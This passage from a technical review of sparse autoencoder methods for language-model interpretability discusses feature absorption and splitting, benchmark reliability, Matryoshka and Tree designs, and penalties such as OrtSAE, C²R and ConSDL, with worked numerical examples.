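Wider dictionaries generally had better reconstructions and latents that were easier to describe. But absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell with width for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting explains the decline. The wider SAEs may also have been less fully trained, because all widths had the same amount of training data. That alone wouldn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs differed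 from the other designs, because their training data didn't increase with width either.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On the much smaller Pythia-160m, their advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may represent concepts such as professions less clearly, which would make SCR less informative.

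### An audit of the metrics

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested six SAE metrics. Five are from the table above, and the sixth is sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

To measure noise, he scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. He used the variation to calculate the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that is reliably detectable from a single run of each.

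| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, fifty latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with fifty latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. TPP and SCR scores also fell during training in some settings, as if training made the SAEs worse.

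Chanin then used artificial data with known features to test whether better SAEs scored higher. He trained 35 SAEs and built an "oracle", a perfect dictionary made from the true features. The oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, SAEs whose directions were closer to the true features tended to score lower on SCR (rank correlation −0.64). He recommends against using SCR or TPP.

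Sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well, but its scores levelled off too early. With 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score therefore could not distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

Small changes to a design are especially hard to judge. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, each from three random seeds. The versions differed clearly on only 7 of 34 measurements, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best for each seed. Variation between seeds could also obscure the differences in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison of three, five and ten dictionaries.

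### Partly random SAEs

Another way to test a metric is to give it an SAE that could not have learned much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of control on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B:

- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change
- a frozen encoder, with random weights, so that training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder
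- a "soft-frozen" decoder, with directions that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points

The soft-frozen SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 vs. 0.72).

A soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal about a feature. Its direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

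The fully frozen controls are stricter and did worse on some metrics. At 160 active latents, they explained about 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a trained JumpReLU SAE. With a frozen decoder, RAVEL scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Sparse probing scores hardly changed. At 225 active latents, the trained SAE and the frozen-decoder SAE both scored 0.70 and the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

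### Which claims survive

The table compares the metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best with the results of these checks.

| Metric | Chanin's audit | Partly random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Not tested | Not among the main tests |
| Sparse probing | Tracks true features but can reach its ceiling | Close to trained SAEs |
| RAVEL | Low noise in the combined score, but no check against known features | Soft-frozen SAEs match trained ones, fully frozen ones don't |
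| SCR | Unreliable | Not among the main tests |
| TPP | Unreliable | Not among the main tests |

The reduction in absorption is the best supported claim, even though neither check tested the absorption score. The fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is much larger than the differences that caused problems for other metrics. The worked example shows why absorption should fall, and Cao and colleagues independently found less absorption on another language model. But these scores come from first-letter tasks, so the size of the improvement may not hold for other kinds of concept.

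The claim that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts more cleanly is weaker because much of the evidence for it comes from SCR and TPP, though the lower overlap between decoder directions still supports it. The sparse probing and RAVEL results may reflect real advantages of Matryoshka SAEs over other trained SAEs, but a high score on either doesn't establish that an SAE has found the network's own features.

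Korznikov and colleagues tested feature recovery on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, while TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent and TopK SAEs 43 per cent. These results show that nesting isn't a general remedy for poor recovery. They are only weak evidence about how well Matryoshka SAEs recover a hierarchy, because the features occurred independently, with no parents or children.

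### Does nesting impose a hierarchy?

The main objection to these designs is that they would produce general latents whether or not the network has general features. A small dictionary can lower its error by covering common patterns, even if the network's features are all independent. Its latents could then be blends of unrelated features that look like parents of the later, more specific latents. Korznikov and colleagues' data give this concern some support. When features varied in frequency, the Matryoshka SAE missed some of the most common ones, which other designs recovered, but it found slightly more of the moderately common ones.

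A Tree SAE carries a larger risk, because a latent with a parent can fire only when the parent fires. If the features they represent are independent, the child latent will miss every case in which its feature occurs without the parent's.

Arguably, these methods constrain latents less than a fixed hierarchy would. A Matryoshka SAE only orders its latents, and any latent can fire without the earlier ones. A Tree SAE assigns parents to latents, but it can leave independent latents without a parent.

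Hierarchies also appear in SAEs that have no nesting. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. They compared the latents with the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Ninety latents at layer 36 each fired on several image classes that together made up a complete higher category, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Neither the SAE nor DINOv2 was given the tree. This is good evidence that activations can contain general categories, but it comes from one model, and it doesn't show that DINOv2 uses those categories.

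Interventions give more direct evidence that a network uses a feature. Chanin and colleagues' ablations on "short" showed that Gemma used a general feature even where the general latent did not activate. Researchers could run a similar test on a candidate parent feature from a Matryoshka or Tree SAE. They would remove the parent's direction from the network's activations on inputs that contain the child, then check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected from the parent's meaning.

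## Penalties on redundancy and repair after training

Matryoshka and Tree SAEs change how a dictionary is organised. Other methods keep an ordinary dictionary and change the training objective to penalise redundant latents. A third option is to leave training unchanged and afterwards merge latents, group them or read several at once.

### Penalties on decoder similarity

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) adds two small terms to the loss to reduce splitting. Both use the matrix of cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions. One term is the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The other averages each latent's highest similarity with any other latent. Ayonrinde reports that the terms seemed to reduce unwanted splitting and prevent "dictionary collapse", in which many directions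 start to align, but gives no measurements.

The two terms treat exact copies differently, as four directions in a plane show:

| Directions | Sum of squared similarities | Average highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies along each axis | 8 | 1 |
| At 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees | 8 | 0.71 |

The Frobenius norm is the same for both dictionaries, although one consists entirely of duplicates. It does discourage larger groups of duplicates, since four identical directions would give a sum of 16. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) still penalises the squared similarities of all pairs, to keep interventions on one latent from affecting others.

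*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises each latent only for its similarity to its nearest neighbour. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would be slow, so the method divides the latents at random into eight chunks at each training step. It finds each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent in its chunk, and the penalty is the average of the squares of these values. Two near-copies land in the same chunk about once in eight steps, which is often enough over a long training run. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, at five times the strength, added 11 per cent to the training time of a BatchTopK SAE.

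The table gives their results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 active latents.

| SAE | Variance explained | Similarity to nearest neighbour | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

The penalty directly enforces low similarity, so the fall in absorption is better evidence that it helps. If the parent and child features are perpendicular, a clean child latent has a cosine of 0 with its parent, and a fully absorbed one that points equally along both features has a cosine of 0.71. But a child latent that fires very strongly, like the one for "short", needs only a little of the parent's direction, so its cosine with the parent can stay low. This may be why some absorption remains.

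Korznikov and colleagues also decomposed BatchTopK latents into combinations of OrtSAE latents. For example, they split a latent that fired only on "Queen" into one for "Queen" and another for royal titles in general. They also report that 9 per cent of OrtSAE latents had no BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.2, while 1.5 per cent of BatchTopK latents had no such match in OrtSAE. Some of the unmatched OrtSAE latents may represent new features, but others may be directions that the penalty pushed away from a real feature.

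### Features that really are close together

A similarity penalty applies to latents with close directions, whether they are redundant or represent different features whose directions are close. Suppose two features never occur together, their directions have a cosine of 0.8, and the SAE has one latent for each. The penalty is the squared cosine of the latents' directions. If it has a tenth of the weight of the reconstruction error, the loss is lowest when the latents' cosine is 0.66, and each latent misses about 1 per cent of its feature's squared length. If the features are ten times rarer, the error counts a tenth as much but the penalty is unchanged. The cosine then falls to 0.17, and each latent misses 14 per cent. The SAE could avoid this error by letting both latents fire on both features, but it would then need an extra active latent, and neither latent would detect just one feature.

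The cost thus falls mainly on rare features. OrtSAE's small loss of explained variance doesn't rule this out, because common features dominate that average.

Some accounts of feature geometry predict such closeness. *From Flat to Hierarchical* assumes that features at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but that features at the same level can overlap. On that view, it would be right to separate "dog" from "labrador" but wrong to force "labrador" and "poodle" apart.

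An SAE's encoder can distinguish two similar decoder directions without moving them apart. O'Neill and colleagues found that latents with a close neighbour tended to have encoder directions that differed more from their decoder directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a penalty that pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to every other top-level latent's decoder direction, to avoid having several latents for "dog". Two distinct decoder directions can satisfy this condition even if their cosine is 0.8, but exact copies cannot, because an encoder that responds to one copy's direction also responds to the other's.

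However, the condition doesn't prevent absorption. In the earlier derivation, the absorbed parent's encoder is p − δc and the child's decoder is c + δp. Their dot product is δ − δ = 0, so they are perpendicular however much the child absorbs. The condition also cannot hold exactly for more latents than there are dimensions, which limits it to small groups such as the top level.

### Consistency across a batch

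Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, attribute splitting and absorption to sparsity penalties that treat each input separately. They prove a lemma that extends the earlier derivation of absorption to features of any strength. If a feature of strength z₁ occurs with a perpendicular one of strength z₂, moving a share α of the first feature's direction into the second one's latent lowers the total activation from z₁ + z₂ to

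(1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

The lemma implicitly assumes that the ratio of z₁ to z₂ is the same on every input where both features occur. Otherwise, one fixed direction could not reconstruct all of those inputs.

Their remedy, cross-sample consistency regularisation, uses activations from a whole batch. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds

ρ²(‖fᵢ‖ + ‖fⱼ‖)

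to the loss, averaged over latents. Here ρ is the cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative, and ‖fᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch. If one latent fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs, its norm is 10. If two latents divide those inputs equally, their norms add up to about 14.1, although the total activation is still 100.

The parent and child from the earlier derivation illustrate this for absorption. In a batch of 100 inputs, the parent occurs alone on 20 and with the child on 5, always at strength 1.

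| Share absorbed | Total activation | Sum of batch norms | ρ² | Full penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.50 | 3.82 |

Total activation is again lowest with full absorption, but the sum of batch norms is lowest when the child has absorbed a third of the parent's direction, so this part of the penalty would not remove absorption by itself. In general, its minimum is at

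α = 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the parent's summed squared strength on inputs without the child, and B is the same sum for the child. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1 per cent of the absorption pairs in their trained SAEs lay above this point, where the norms favour less absorption. The median ratio A/B was about 82, which puts the minimum at about 0.10.

The factor ρ² removes the remaining incentive if the parent and child are perpendicular. It also accounts for most of the rise in the full penalty in the table. C²R is therefore closer to OrtSAE than the lemma suggests, but its penalty on similar directions is weaker for latents that rarely fire. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, 4.6 per cent of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.9 per cent for C²R and 0.06 per cent for a plain BatchTopK SAE.

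Removing the factor also made the SAE's reconstructions worse. It lowered their score from 0.963 to 0.844, on a scale where 1 means the reconstructions leave Gemma's predictions unchanged and 0 means they do as much damage as deleting the activations.

They trained each design five times on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active:

| SAE | Similarity to nearest neighbour | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Prediction score |
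|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

C²R clearly had less absorption than BatchTopK, but Matryoshka had the least, and the confidence intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap. The evidence on splitting is weaker. The fall from 1.10 to 1.04 latents per letter amounts to one or two fewer splits across the alphabet, and these intervals overlap too. On Qwen3-8B, all four designs had the same number of latents per letter. Adding C²R to a TopK SAE on Gemma reduced absorption more, from 0.268 to 0.075.

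The penalty can apply to two latents that never fire together, because its formula depends only on their directions and batch norms. It therefore also discourages useful refinements whose directions are similar. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may harm distinct features with moderately aligned directions.

### Solving for the activations

ConSDL, the method that Choi and colleagues used to reduce duplicates from thousands to one or none, has no encoder. It repeats three steps:

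1. For each input, it searches for the non-negative activations that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with the dictionary held fixed.
2. It keeps the latents that are active and recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage.
3. It updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error and a similarity penalty. For each active latent, this penalty is (s − μ)², where s is its highest cosine similarity with another latent active on the same input. Pairs below the margin μ incur no penalty.

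To motivate the search for better activations, Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on artificial data with 3,072 known features. The SAE learned the directions almost perfectly, but its encoder's activations had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Searching with the same dictionary raised this to 0.98.

The similarity penalty causes most of the drop in duplicates. With the search alone, 9,270 of 12,288 latents trained on CLIP were duplicates, and adding the penalty reduced that number to 56. The recalculation step mattered more on Pythia-160m, where it eliminated nearly 10,000 latents that never fired.

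Unlike OrtSAE and C²R, ConSDL leaves similar latents alone if they fire on different inputs, so it targets duplication but not splitting. In a ConSDL dictionary for CLIP with 3,072 latents, one latent represented golden retrievers. With 12,288 latents, six similar latents responded to features such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same general latent at both widths.

ConSDL recovered nearly all the features in 16 artificial settings, but those features occurred independently, so the tests don't cover absorption. The search still uses an L1 penalty, which rewards absorption. Searching separately for every input makes training slower. Choi and colleagues tested the method only on relatively small models.

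### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an SAE's activations. It depends on the dictionary's width and how often each latent fires, as well as the number of active latents. Ayonrinde describes MDL-SAE, an approach that uses description length instead of sparsity to choose between SAEs. One could compare dictionaries of increasing width at the same reconstruction error and stop when the description no longer gets shorter.

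A simple code shows which splits this rule would discourage. If the code describes each latent separately, stating whether a latent fires takes an average of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input, where p is how often it fires. Splitting a rare latent into two equal halves adds about one bit each time either half fires, to specify which one it was. The split is worthwhile only if it saves more than that elsewhere, for example by making another active latent unnecessary.

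The table compares two cases in which every active feature has strength 1, so only the firing pattern needs describing.

| Features | One clean latent each | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, independent, each on 10% of inputs | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits with latents for A alone, B alone and both |
| A parent on 25% and its child on 5% | 1.10 bits | 1.01 bits with absorption |

For independent features, the alternative is never shorter under this code, so the rule corrects L1's bias towards combinations. But it still favours absorption. A better code would state whether the parent is present and, only if the parent is present, whether the child is too. The clean and absorbed versions of the hierarchy would then both take 0.99 bits. Description length therefore helps against absorption only if the code accounts for relationships between latents, and even this code doesn't favour the clean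 version.

### Training on the network's output

Ordinary SAE training rewards a latent for reconstructing any variation in the activations, including variation the network doesn't use. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead pass the SAE's output through the rest of the network. Their loss adds an L1 penalty to the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones. A second version also requires the activations in later layers to match the originals, which makes the network less likely to reach the same predictions through different computations.

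For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they compared three SAEs that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training | Active latents per input | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE's directions were also more similar to their nearest neighbours, by an average of 0.17 compared with pure end-to-end training and 0.04 compared with the version that matches later layers. Braun and colleagues interpret the lower similarity in the other two SAEs as less splitting, though similarity can also reflect duplication. They also found a direction with little effect on GPT-2's output that the ordinary SAE reconstructed faithfully and the version that matches later layers did not.

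This supports the idea that some latents describe variation the network doesn't use. End-to-end training doesn't reward an SAE for representing such variation, but the L1 penalty still favors latents that represent combinations.

Pure end-to-end training also produced quite different latents from different random seeds, and the resulting activations in later layers differed much more from the originals. Training to match the original later-layer activations as well largely solved both problems. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

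### Merging, grouping and probing

Merging replaces two latents with one after training. The simplest rule merges any pair whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, but it can combine latents with different uses. For example, one latent might fire on full stops and predict a capital letter, while another fires on decimal points and predicts a digit. Their directions have a cosine of 0.8 because they share a large "dot" component. If another pair has the same cosine but its latents always fire together at equal strength, the rule still treats both pairs the same way.

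| Pair | Where they fire | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and decimal point | Different tokens | A direction midway between them loses 10% of each one's squared length, including everything that distinguished them |
| Near-copies | The same tokens, at the same strength | A latent along the sum of their directions reconstructs their joint output exactly |

Merging the latents for the full stop and the decimal point still leaves the reconstruction 90 per cent right, but the new latent no longer shows whether to expect a capital or a digit. Such mistakes could be common, since only 30 per cent of the pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in Zhang and Wang's survey fired on nearly the same tokens. A safer rule would also require that the activations be proportional and that merging leave the network's predictions unchanged.

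Clustering avoids this loss because it groups similar latents without replacing them. Grouping by decoder direction would still put both dot latents together, but an interpreter could separate them again. Groups can also be more stable across training runs than the latents in them. Choi and colleagues clustered ConSDL's CLIP latents and compared the cluster centres from different runs. Agreement between runs was 0.96 with an average of 48 latents per cluster and 0.88 with an average of three, where 1 is the agreement from clustering the same dictionary twice.

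A probe that uses several latents recovers cases that a single latent misses, without changing the dictionary. On 113 labelled text tasks, probes on TopK latents from Pythia-160m had an average AUC of 0.72 with one latent and 0.80 with five. The increase is consistent with splitting but doesn't establish it.

The difference matters when researchers judge latents one at a time. Cao and colleagues count a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. A latent with no false positives passes if it fires on more than a quarter of the tokens that start with the letter. If five such latents each fired on a different fifth of those tokens, none would pass, but a probe using all five could detect the letter perfectly. The probe would need labelled examples, and an interpreter would still have no single latent for the letter to read or edit.

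| Method | Mainly reduces | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE and similarity-matrix losses | Similar directions; absorption in OrtSAE's case | Accuracy on rare features that are close together |
| C²R | Similar directions and absorption | Some useful refinements |
| ConSDL | Duplication | Training speed |
| Description length | Splits that save too few bits | Protection against absorption |
| End-to-end training | Latents for variation the output doesn't use | Training speed and faithful reconstruction |
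| Merging | Duplication | Distinctions between similar latents |
| Clustering | The work of finding related latents | A single latent per factor |
| Probing several latents | Missed cases from splitting and absorption | Independence from labels |
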